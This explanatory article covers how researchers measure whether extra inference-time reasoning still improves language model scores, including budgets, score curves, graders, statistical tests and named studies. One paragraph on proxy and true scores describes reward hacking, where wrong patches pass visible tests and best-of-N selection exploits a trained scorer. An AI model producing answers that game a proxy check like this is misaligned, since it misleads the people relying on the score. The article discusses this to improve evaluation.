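# When additional inference-time reasoning stops improving task performance

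## What it means for extra reasoning to stop helping

A large language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every token takes computation to produce. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task, and researchers usually count it in tokens. Users can increase it without changing the model by letting it reason at greater length, asking it for more attempts, or leaving it running longer with its tools. Since 2024 this has been one of the main ways to get better results from an existing model. Extra compute keeps adding to the bill even after results stop improving, so developers, users and evaluators all need to know where that point is.

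Suppose a software team asks a model three times to fix the same bug in an open-source program, a date parser that rejects 29 February. The model gets the same bug report and tools each time, but the token limit rises from 100,000 to one million and then to ten million. With the smallest limit, the model runs out of tokens before it finds the faulty function. With one million, it submits a patch that passes the project's tests. With ten million, it submits a longer patch that also passes.

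The third run used up to ten times as many tokens as the second and earned the same mark, but that does not yet show that the extra tokens were wasted. Models generate text partly at random, so a repeat at one million tokens might fail, and the larger budget may make success more reliable, which single runs cannot show. The tests may also miss differences between the two patches. The longer patch could handle century years that the shorter one gets wrong, or it could break something that no test covers. Harder bugs might also require the extra nine million tokens. Before calling the third budget wasted, the team would want to try many bugs, run each several times at every budget, and check the patches with a method that was not used to produce them.

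### Ways of raising the budget

The cap in this example is a reasoning budget, the limit or setting that determines how much inference compute a model may use on a task. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the general case as a function F(f, x; c), where f is a model with frozen parameters, x is the input and c is the budget, which may count samples, reasoning steps, verification rounds or tool calls. When c is at its baseline value, the function describes ordinary use of the model. Because f stays the same, any difference in the result for the same x comes from c and chance.

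Sequential scaling uses more compute to continue one line of work. Parallel scaling uses it to make several independent attempts, then chooses among the answers or combines them, for instance by majority vote. One common parallel method, best-of-N, draws N answers and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. The failures in the table below come from Niu and colleagues' survey and from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks at compute budgets far above the usual ones.

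| Way of raising the budget | Direction | What the extra tokens pay for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Sequential | More intermediate steps before the answer | An early mistake carries through the later steps |
| More revision rounds | Sequential | Criticism of a draft, then a new draft | The model replaces a right answer with a wrong one |
| Longer agent runs (a model acting through tools) | Sequential | More tool calls, more chances to recover from errors | The agent submits near-identical answers in a loop |
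| More samples | Parallel | Fresh answers to the same prompt | The samples share an error, or the selector picks badly |

The best way to use extra reasoning depends on the task. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* that revision suits easier problems, where the first draft is usually on the right track and needs repair. Harder problems may require trying several quite different approaches, so independent samples or a search over partial solutions may suit them better.

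Most users of commercial models choose a reasoning effort, a setting that changes how much the model reasons, rather than a token count. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some of them, and it bills the hidden reasoning tokens as output. Anthropic offers five levels for its Claude models, from "low" to "max". Its developer documentation, *Effort*, describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, a Claude model still thinks about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at a higher level. Effort also changes the number of tool calls, so two levels can differ in more than the length of the reasoning.

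Rising token use is weak evidence that the extra tokens are improving answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates using more compute on the same task from using more because models now take on larger tasks. The second effect is large. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. Only a comparison on the same tasks can show whether the extra compute helped.

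### Four outcomes

Such a comparison yields a score curve, which shows the model's score on a set of tasks as a function of its reasoning budget. To build theirs, McFadyen and colleagues record the token count at which the model first submitted its best answer in each run. The curve's value at any budget is the average score the runs had earned within that many tokens. They plot budget on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the tokens by the same factor.

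If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI stresses. On AISI's suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of ten million tokens or more. An evaluator who stopped at one million would have recorded those as failures of ability. A flat curve can also understate ability. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a turn limit or a timeout can halt a run long before its tokens run out, which flattens the curve for reasons unrelated to the model.

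A **plateau** is the part of a score curve where increasing the budget adds less than a stated small amount to the score. The amount has to be stated because almost any curve counts as flat if the threshold is high enough. McFadyen and colleagues take the gain over the last doubling of the budget, divide it by log₁₀ 2 to express it per tenfold increase, and count anything under one percentage point as weak remaining growth. This threshold is equivalent to a gain of about 0.3 points over the last doubling. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a grader marks against physicians' criteria, is well below it: raising the budget roughly 600-fold, from 16,000 tokens to ten million, added only 0.3 points. SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, is close to the threshold. Raising the budget from 16 million tokens to 30 million also added 0.3 points on average, but this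 was less than one doubling, so the gain is about one point per tenfold increase. Some models were above the threshold and others below it, so a slightly different threshold would have changed the conclusion.

A **decline** is the part of the curve where more budget lowers the score. Niu and colleagues cite work in which accuracy first rises with reasoning length and then falls, as early mistakes spread and the model overthinks. Some scoring methods cannot show a decline. McFadyen and colleagues credit each run with its best submission, so a solved task stays solved and the curve can only rise or level off. When they rescored the runs that had no feedback by the first or last submission, which is closer to what a user would receive, solve rates dropped on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. There was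 no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct patch kept it.

The remaining outcome is **a gain too small to be worth its cost**. Performance still improves, but whether the improvement is worth paying for depends on prices and stakes, which the performance curve doesn't show. On SWE-Bench Pro, a gain of 0.3 of a point means about one more success in every 370 runs, at up to 14 million extra tokens a run. That is a poor bargain for routine maintenance but perhaps a good one for fixing a flaw in a payment system. Developers now advise customers on this tradeoff. Anthropic says that its current flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, achieves most of the gain at "high", and that "max" is slower and more expensive than the level below it, "often for only a small gain". It adds that "max" can cause the older Claude Opus 4.7 to overthink some tasks, which would be a decline in performance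 rather than a small gain. OpenAI tells users to choose its "xhigh" level only when their own evaluations show a clear benefit that justifies the delay and expense. Evaluators must also choose a token budget, and AISI notes that they will underestimate a model if the budget is too low and spend money on unproductive tokens if it is too high.

### Finding a right answer and recognising it

With parallel attempts, "the score" can mean either coverage or the accuracy of the answer finally chosen. Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. It rises almost automatically with more attempts. If a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, then 50 independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But a user who can't tell which of the 50 attempts are correct still has a 5% chance of picking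 a correct one.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured both coverage, the chance that at least one sampled answer is correct, and the accuracy of the final answer selected from the samples. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem. When C of N answers were correct, they calculated coverage for k samples as 1 − (N−C choose k)/(N choose k), which is the chance that k answers picked at random from the N would include a correct one. On MATH, a set of competition problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.44%. The accuracy of the selected answer, which is the one a user would get, rose by less than one point over the same range. The largest gain from any of their selection methods, which were majority voting and reward models, was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

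When a program can check answers, it can pick out a correct one from many attempts, provided its checks are reliable. Brown and colleagues also gave another model 250 attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, and the share solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56%. A bug counted as solved if an attempt passed the repository's own tests, so the 56% figure is only as reliable as those tests.

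Selection can also work well without a perfect checker. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, reports an average of 74% on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, with one sample per problem. A vote among 64 samples raised that to 83%, and ranking 1,000 samples with a learned scorer raised it to 93%. A version of o1 with further programming training entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when its submissions were selected using public tests, model-written tests and a learned scorer. Random selection would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. The model could therefore produce many higher-scoring solutions that its selector failed to include among the 50 submissions.

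The proxy score is the score someone uses to choose or improve answers. The true score is the quality they care about, which they have to estimate with a stronger check that had no part in producing the answer. In the date parser example, the visible tests supply the proxy score, and the true score is whether the program now handles dates correctly. A wrong patch that passes the tests is a false positive. If a team plots the proxy score, the curve can keep rising after the true score has levelled off. This is a kind of reward hacking, and selection alone can cause it. Snell and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a scorer on a public set of human labels and found that even plain best-of-N exploited it easily. They suspected this happened because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4, while their own candidates came from a different model, PaLM 2.

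### Four kinds of grader

Developers train a reward model to score answers, usually from human preferences or correctness labels. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute*, divide reward models for reasoning tasks into outcome models, which learn from whether the final answer was right, and process models, which learn from whether each step was right. Process models can locate an error partway through a solution, but labeling each step takes more human effort. Snell and colleagues avoided that effort by having the base model finish the solution many times from each step and recording how often the final answer was correct.

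An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or compare two. It needs no special training, and it can grade essays or medical advice as readily as arithmetic. How hard the task is depends a lot on what the judge is given. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded HealthBench answers against criteria that physicians had written for each conversation, which is easier than deciding unaided whether the advice is good.

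An executable check is a program that accepts or rejects an answer by running it. Unit tests run a patch on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, and a proof checker such as Lean checks a formal proof line by line. Lean accepts only proofs that establish the formal statement, whereas unit tests cover the inputs their author thought of. Evaluators therefore often keep a set of hidden tests that the model never sees and use them only for the final score.

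A blinded human grader scores or compares answers without knowing which budget or system produced them. For example, OpenAI had human trainers compare anonymised answers from o1-preview, an early version of o1, and the older GPT-4o, and vote for the one they preferred. They favoured o1-preview by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. The two models differed in training as well as in amount of reasoning, so the votes cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

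### How inference compute became a second lever

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more data. Sampling many answers and filtering them was already an established technique, especially in competitive programming, but few treated it as a general alternative to a bigger model. In August 2024, Snell and colleagues gave a PaLM 2 model extra inference compute on MATH problems and compared it with a model about 14 times larger, keeping total compute equal. The smaller model often did better on easy and intermediate questions. On the hardest ones, extra inference compute helped very little, and a larger model was the better use of compute. They also found that choosing the inference method according to a question's difficulty could match best-of-N with about a quarter of the compute.

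OpenAI announced o1 the following month. The company had trained the model to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. o1's accuracy on AIME rose steadily as it spent more compute on reasoning. Inference compute then became a second way to improve performance, alongside training.

The first signs of a limit came in January 2025, when researchers released s1, a model trained on only 1,000 worked examples. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it short or by adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop, a technique called budget forcing. Its score on competition mathematics rose with longer reasoning and then flattened.

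Much stronger models have since replaced PaLM 2, o1 and s1, and the budgets at which those older models levelled off are a poor guide to where current models will. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models they tested, both from 2025, plateaued early, while most of the later ones were still improving at larger budgets.

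## How to design a test that varies only the reasoning budget

Suppose the team with the date parser collects 100 bugs and runs the same model on each one twice, once with a budget of one million tokens and once with ten million. If the score is higher with ten million, the team can credit the extra tokens only if nothing else changed. But a larger budget tends to change other things too. The agent takes more turns, sees more test results, and builds up a history too long for the model to read at once. For this reason, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole inference procedure as what is being tested: the model, the prompt, the sampling settings, any scorer, the stopping rule, and even the numerical format of the computation.

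### What must stay fixed

| Keep fixed | How it can leak into the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider updates the model between the low-budget and high-budget runs |
| Prompt | A sentence announcing the budget changes behaviour for reasons unrelated to the budget |
| Tools | The longer runs get a higher limit on tool calls as well as on tokens |
| Context handling | Only long runs outgrow the context window and lose part of their history |
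| Time and turn limits | A timeout ends long runs before they have used their tokens |
| Feedback | Longer runs submit more answers and learn from more verdicts |
| Grader | A judge prefers longer answers, or knows which budget produced them |

Adding a single sentence to the prompt can change the results, even if the sentence is irrelevant to the task. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested an open coding model on repairing 136 short Python programs, with four runs per program in each condition. The model repaired 73.5% of them with only a distant safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and 53.5% with a cap of 1,532 tokens that the prompt did not mention. Announcing the cap raised the rate by 4.4 points, to 57.9%. A placebo sentence of similar length, which said only that the task belonged to a batch of evaluations, raised it by 7.2 points, to 60.7%,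 so the gain from the announcement is not evidence that knowing the budget helped.

Feedback is harder to hold constant, because it often grows with the budget. Oracle feedback tells the model during the task whether its submitted answer is correct, so a model that submits ten answers gets ten verdicts and gains information as well as compute. To separate the two, McFadyen and colleagues ran every task in their main experiment both with oracle feedback and with a neutral message that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submission added 25.2 points with verdicts and 9.3 without. The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where it added 16.0 points with verdicts and 12.7 without. They also removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, since a model could solve those by elimination. Oracle feedback is realistic for a programmer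 who runs tests while working, but much less so for someone asking a medical question.

Some differences appear only in long runs, even when every run follows the same rules. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, once a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. If performance levels off at several million tokens, details lost in the summaries could be part of the cause, so an evaluator should record how often the history was summarised.

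Stopping rules can also leave a large budget unused. To avoid spending tokens on loops, McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a judge model found three or more consecutive answers equivalent. This rule ended at least 99.5% of HealthBench runs, so the flat HealthBench curve describes models that could have used ten million tokens but almost never did. The same experiments capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per model call at every budget, so their curves show the value of longer runs with more calls, not of longer reasoning within a call.

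Readers of published scores can rarely check these details. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues examined, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit, and 93% gave no cap on turns.

### What each way of setting the budget distorts

Effort settings are easy to use, but their levels have no unit. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, states that "low", "high" and "max" correspond to 50, 75 and 100 on a scale used in training. Going from "high" to "max" does not double any specific quantity. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats effort levels as ordered within one agent, and does not assume that one company's "medium" matches another's. The setting may also have little effect. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that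 reasoning about arithmetic problems was almost the same length at low and high effort.

A model at high effort can also reach its output limit before it finishes answering. Hariri and colleagues gave the open model gpt-oss-20b up to 81,920 tokens per answer on competition mathematics. It hit that limit on 16% of answers at high effort and on none at low effort. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort because at high effort it used up its 64,000 output tokens before finishing its visible answer. At medium effort it beat two other models running at high effort. The researchers count this as evidence against the view that more reasoning is better, but the comparison changes the model as well as the effort.

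Asking for a number of tokens in the prompt is even less reliable. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024, so a fourfold increase in the requested budget increased reasoning only 1.7-fold. Accuracy stayed flat, but the experiment had varied the amount of reasoning much less than intended.

A hard cap controls token use by ending the run when the tokens run out. However, *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) and many other evaluations count an unfinished answer as wrong, so at small budgets the score partly measures whether the model finished. Nabi and colleagues found during development that their planned cap was too low for the model to make even one call on seven of eleven tasks, and they changed the rule before collecting results. At large budgets, raising the cap can have little effect. A search agent in *Budget-Aware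 Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) made an average of 13.8 searches when it was allowed 30 tool calls and 14.2 when it was allowed 100.

Budget forcing avoids unfinished answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) shortened the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, so the model answered with whatever it had worked out by then. They extended the reasoning by suppressing that marker and appending "Wait".

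Cutting reasoning short can raise the score even if the shorter reasoning is no better, because it leaves tokens for the answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) forced models to start answering after anywhere from zero to 28,000 tokens of reasoning, within a fixed total of 32,000. Several small models scored higher with a well-chosen cutoff than when they reasoned freely. Part of that gain may come from runs that would otherwise have used all 32,000 tokens on reasoning and never written the program. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) included a forced-stop condition that ended reasoning at 512 tokens but allowed 1,500 more for the answer, while the comparison condition had 512 in total. The paper acknowledges that its result is evidence for the combined change, not for the forced stop alone.

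Adding "Wait" also inserts text the model did not choose. When Muennighoff and colleagues suppressed the end of reasoning twice and added nothing, accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 93.0% to 90.2%. When they added "Wait" each time, it stayed at 93.0%. The accuracy curve therefore depends on the inserted text as well as the number of tokens. Suppressing the end too often could also send the model into repetitive loops, and a plateau caused by loops might not appear if the model could use its budget freely.

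Taking more samples is the least intrusive way to vary the reasoning budget because it leaves each attempt unchanged. The hard part is then choosing among the answers.

### Cutting one long run or starting separate runs

An evaluator can get a whole score curve from one long run per task by checking what the model had achieved at several points. This saves money and removes some of the random variation between runs. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gave models 256,000 tokens and then calculated what they would have scored with limits from 1,000 to 32,000, arguing that this isolates the effect of the limit. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) instead kept only the first part of each reasoning text and asked the model to answer from it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) interrupted models after a given fraction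 of their full reasoning. Hard questions get more tokens before the interruption than easy ones, so each point on the resulting curve mixes different token budgets.

Running a model separately at each budget, and telling it the budget in advance, measures something different from cutting a long run short. A model told it has ten million tokens might read the whole code base before touching the date parser. If it is cut off at one million, it has no patch and scores zero. If it had been told it had only one million, it might have gone straight to the faulty function. Greenblatt makes this point about the cost curves of the evaluation group METR, which came from stopping agents early. If an agent finishes some necessary part of the task only near the end of its budget, such a curve understates what it could do at low cost and overstates the gain from extra budget.

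The two methods agree only if a model's behaviour depends on what has happened so far and not on how much budget it expects to have left. Researchers disagree about how much that expectation matters. *Budget-Aware Tool Use* reports that telling search agents about their budget improved their results, while Nabi and colleagues found no benefit over the placebo in program repair. The program-repair runs were capped at about 1,500 tokens, which leaves little to plan, so that result may not carry over to runs of millions of tokens. A careful evaluator would collect separate runs at two or three budgets and check the cut-off curve against them.

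Cutting reasoning off at several points can also make a model seem to have a sudden breakthrough. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) stopped two small models partway through MATH problems and gave them 1,024 more reasoning tokens to finish. The success rate may jump between stopping points only because the remaining work has become short enough to fit into 1,024 tokens. Bulut therefore compared each continuation with a fresh attempt that had the same total number of tokens. Of 178 model-problem pairs, only one passed the test for a real breakthrough, which required the partial reasoning to give a large advantage that a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens could not match. In the nine long runs where an exact comparison was possible, continuing always beat starting again. The earlier reasoning helped mostly by saving tokens.

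### Why long reasoning and wrong answers go together

Hard problems make a model reason for longer and also make it fail more often, so length and error would be correlated even if extra reasoning always helped. In the logs of almost any reasoning model, wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, but this correlation alone doesn't show that too much reasoning causes mistakes.

Bulut shows how strongly problem difficulty can affect results. Across 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty that ignored the reasoning ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 87% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A predictor based on the model's early internal activity scored 85%, but this fell to 50% when Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem. Its earlier score had reflected how hard each problem was rather than whether a particular attempt was going badly.

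Comparing short and long attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but it still doesn't show the effect of extra reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers to 30 AIME problems until the reasoning for each fell below a chosen limit, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. When they instead used budget forcing to control how long the same model reasoned about the same problems, accuracy rose with length before flattening. Their explanation is that short answers tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones often contain mistakes and backtracking. Selecting attempts by length therefore produced an apparent decline, and the researchers saw the effect of the budget only when they set the length themselves.

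Task size can also be confused with reasoning budget, because larger tasks use more tokens whether or not extra tokens would improve the result on a given task. Greenblatt suggests measuring the model's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. If a task twice as long takes twice the tokens, that share stays the same, because the model uses no more tokens per unit of work. Testing the same 100 bugs at every budget removes this problem. Plotting separate curves for short and long tasks also helps, since a plateau on short tasks can hide continued gains on long ones.

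### Which answer counts

A run with a large budget may submit several answers. Suppose the model's first patch for a date parser fails, its second works, and its third breaks the program again. The run fails if we score the first or last answer, but succeeds from the second patch onwards if we score the best answer so far.

Scoring the first answer suits a test of whether more reasoning before answering helps. Scoring the last answer, which is usually what a user receives, can reveal a decline. Best-so-far scoring can't, because the score never falls. McFadyen and colleagues define a run's score at budget t as S(t) = s · 1(κ ≤ t), where s is the best score in the run and κ is the number of tokens at which the run first reached it. The term 1(κ ≤ t) switches from zero to one when t reaches κ and stays there. The formula also ignores lower scores reached earlier, so a HealthBench run that scores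 0.50 early and 0.51 much later gets no credit until the later answer.

The any-correct rule counts a problem as solved if any of several independent attempts is correct. It measures coverage, which another attempt can never lower. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 answers to each of 120 competition problems from each of 20 model configurations. The median configuration solved 56% of the problems with one attempt and had at least one correct answer on 82% with 80 attempts. All 80 answers were correct on only 15%. More attempts can never raise a score that requires every answer to be correct, so neither measure can replace a score for the answer that the system finally submits.

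### What 100 paired tasks can show

Suppose the model fixes 60 of the team's 100 bugs with one million tokens and 64 with ten million. It fixes 55 at both budgets and fails on 31 at both. The larger budget adds nine fixes and loses five, for a net gain of four percentage points.

Only the 14 bugs with different outcomes help compare the two budgets. If the budget made no difference, each of these bugs would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the probability that 14 tosses would split at least as unevenly as nine to five. This p-value is 2 × 3,473/16,384, or about 0.42, so a split this uneven would be common even if the extra tokens had no effect.

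The confidence interval is more informative. The standard error of the difference is √(9 + 5 − (9 − 5)²/100)/100, or about 3.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +11 points. The data fit a small loss, no change, or a gain large enough to justify the cost, so the team can't conclude that there is a gain or a plateau. Bulut similarly describes some null results as "absences of detected gain, not demonstrations of equivalence". At these rates of gain and loss, the team would need roughly 680 bugs for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gain.

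To show a plateau, the team has to decide what gain would matter before seeing the results. Suppose it would not pay for nine million extra tokens per bug to gain less than five points. An equivalence test assumes that the budgets differ by at least five points and checks whether the data rule that out in both directions. To pass, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −5 and +5. Here it runs from about −2 to +10, so the test fails. If the true difference were zero and the outcomes still differed on 14% of bugs, the team would need about 480 bugs for an 80% chance of passing, or about 1,330 with a three-point threshold. Showing that extra reasoning has stopped helping can therefore take more data than showing that it helps.

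Nabi and colleagues set their smallest effect of interest at ten points. The difference between the budget announcement and the placebo was −2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −6.2 to +0.7. The whole interval was well within ten points of zero, so they could rule out a large benefit from the announcement on these programs. A threshold set in advance can also stop researchers from claiming too much. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* required a difference of at least five percentage points, and in one comparison it measured six, with an interval from 3.8 to 8.5. The paper called this result inconclusive because the interval included five, even though it excluded zero.

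Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty caused by chance in the model's output. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of success on each of 28 of the team's bugs at both budgets, and its result on each of the other 72 never changes. Single runs at the two budgets would then disagree on 14 bugs on average, as in the example, even though the budget has no effect. With five runs per bug at each budget, the 95% margin of error shrinks from about 7.3 points to 3.3. A small number of repeats can still mislead. Bulut notes that a model with a true success rate of 50% succeeds in at least three of four attempts 31% of the time.

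Running each task more times does not make up for having too few tasks. Repeated runs on the same bug are not independent, so Nabi and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks together with all their runs. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 problems, so the rise from 50% to 57% that Muennighoff and colleagues report for budget forcing is a difference of two problems. Hariri and colleagues add that resampling only the questions leaves out the variation from generating new answers. Answers can vary even when a model always picks its most likely next token, because differences in numerical precision or in how the computer groups requests can change which token it picks when the top candidates are nearly tied, and this can alter the rest of the answer.

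### Spending the same amount in sequence or in parallel

Comparing one run of ten million tokens with ten runs of ten million each is unfair, because the ten runs use ten times as many tokens. McFadyen and colleagues instead divided a fixed total among one, two, five or ten runs. At the largest budgets tested, ten short runs beat one long run by 60.6% to 41.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only by 70.1% to 67.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Ten runs began to beat one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only near nine or ten million on FrontierMath, where each attempt needs a long stretch of work before it makes progress. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten runs than with one.

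These figures measure coverage, so they leave out the compute used to choose an answer and the errors made in choosing it. Hariri and colleagues require a matched comparison to count everything that goes into the final answer: generation, discarded attempts, scorer calls, and the final selection. A selector that compares every pair among 80 answers makes 3,160 comparisons, which can take more compute than generating some of the answers. Waiting time needs a separate measurement, since ten parallel runs may finish much sooner than one long run that uses the same compute.

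### Turning a curve into a number

A full score curve is the most informative result, but people often want a single figure for comparing models. Suppose a model fixes 40% of bugs at $1 per bug, 52% at $10 and 54% at $100. The same curve gives several different figures:

| Measure | How to read it from the curve | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed cost | Choose a budget and read off the score | 52% at $10 |
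| Score at a practical plateau | Find where a tenfold increase adds less than a stated amount, here 3 points | 52% |
| Cost to reach a fixed score | Choose a score, here 50%, and find the lowest budget that reaches it | About $7 |
| Return to spending | Points gained per tenfold increase | 12, then 2 |
| Value after cost | Subtract the cost from the value of the fixes, here $100 each | $39, $42 and −$46 per bug |

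Score at a fixed cost works well when the curve is nearly flat but can mislead when it is still rising. Using a practical plateau avoids choosing an arbitrary budget, but the plateau's position depends on the threshold, and some curves never reach one. This model would have no plateau within the tested range under the threshold McFadyen and colleagues use, one point per tenfold increase. Cost to reach a fixed score is useful for tracking how quickly a given ability becomes cheaper, but it is undefined for a model that never reaches that score. The return to spending shows whether the curve is still rising, but not how high it is.

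Value after cost is the measure closest to the decision a user faces. In this example, the best of the three budgets is $10, although the score keeps rising up to $100. If each fix were worth $10,000, the best budget would be $100. An evaluator can also compare the model with people by finding the largest budget at which the model still does at least as well as a person given the same money. This requires a score curve for people too, which the evaluator can measure by paying them to work on the same tasks for different lengths of time.

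## Experiments on questions with known answers

On mathematics contests, science exams and trivia sets, an evaluator can check the model's answers against an answer key, so a change in the score is unlikely to come from the grading. But the model may have seen the questions in training. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet at low effort answered two AIME 2025 problems in about ten tokens each, too few for any working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest. Memorised answers tend to be right at every token budget, so they flatten the curve of score against budget even if reasoning helps on unfamiliar problems.

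### Making small models keep going

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1 model. The researchers lengthened the reasoning by repeatedly inserting "Wait". On GSM-8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the smallest model normally reasoned for 385 tokens and got 82.2% right. Accuracy rose to 87.3% at an average of 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. With 1,320 questions, these changes are far larger than chance would produce. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other two models and on two harder sets of mathematics problems.

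In one example, someone buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The model correctly gave the profit as $70,000 at its normal reasoning length and after 5,000 tokens, but answered −$10,000 after 12,000 tokens.

In a second condition, the researchers fixed the exact number of reasoning tokens, which itself caused some errors. When asked to simplify √242, the model had the right answer, 11√2, after 256 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the reasoning broke off in the middle of a factorisation, and the final answer was 2. Such cutoffs can't explain the main result, because the condition in the previous paragraph did not cut the reasoning at a fixed count.

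The same amount of compute, about 16,000 tokens per question, raised accuracy on GSM-8K to about 92% when the researchers divided it among many separate attempts and took a majority vote.

### The variance model

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gain is an "illusion". The model did get more questions right, but they claim that "Wait" makes its answers more varied, which can raise the average score for a while even if the reasoning is no better.

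Their mathematical model places answers on a number line. The model's answers follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with variance s². The reward is a second bell curve, with variance r², centred on the best answer. Let d be the distance between the two centres and v = s² + r². The average reward is then

E = (1/√(2πv)) · exp(−d²/(2v)).

Increasing the spread of answers raises v. This increases the exponential term because more answers land near the target, but it shrinks the term in front because more answers also land far away on both sides. Setting the derivative of log E to zero gives −1/(2v) + d²/(2v²) = 0, so the reward peaks at v = d², when the answers have variance s² = d² − r². If d² is no larger than r², the model is already close to the target and any extra spread lowers the reward.

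For example, when d = 2 and r² = 1, the average reward is 0.054 if the answers have no variance, rises to 0.121 at a variance of 3, and falls to 0.074 at a variance of 24. The curve rises and falls like the one for GSM-8K, even though the centre of the answers never moves closer to the target.

The researchers tested whether inserting "Wait" makes the answers more varied by sampling several final answers after each insertion and measuring their entropy, which increases with variety. On GSM-8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy gained 1.5 points, and then to 3.0 as accuracy fell below its starting level.

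These measurements fit the theory but don't establish it. Entropy and error could both rise because the reasoning has become repetitive or strayed from the problem. A stronger test, which the paper doesn't report, would increase the variety of answers without lengthening the reasoning, for instance by sampling more randomly, and check whether accuracy follows the same curve.

The theory also assumes that longer reasoning doesn't shift the centre of the distribution of answers. This is disputed for models trained to reason at length, because working through an algebra problem can replace a wrong answer with the right one. The bell-shaped reward also fits arithmetic poorly, since an answer of 41 gets no credit if the correct answer is 42. The variance model therefore shows that performance can rise and then fall without better reasoning, but not that this is what happens in models trained to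 reason at length.

### Questions built to mislead

Much larger models can also do worse with more reasoning when the question contains distracting information. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,500 questions of the form "You have an apple and an orange. Calculate how many fruits you have." The answer is always 2, but each question includes one to five irrelevant statements, such as probabilities. A second set used snippets of Python code instead.

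The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled condition, they asked for a given amount of reasoning and told the model to use all of it, or chose an effort level for OpenAI's models. In the natural condition, they didn't mention length. They collected five answers to each question, sorted them from shortest to longest reasoning, and compared accuracy at each rank. Only the controlled condition tests the effect of a reasoning budget, because the natural one sets no budget and only sorts answers by length.

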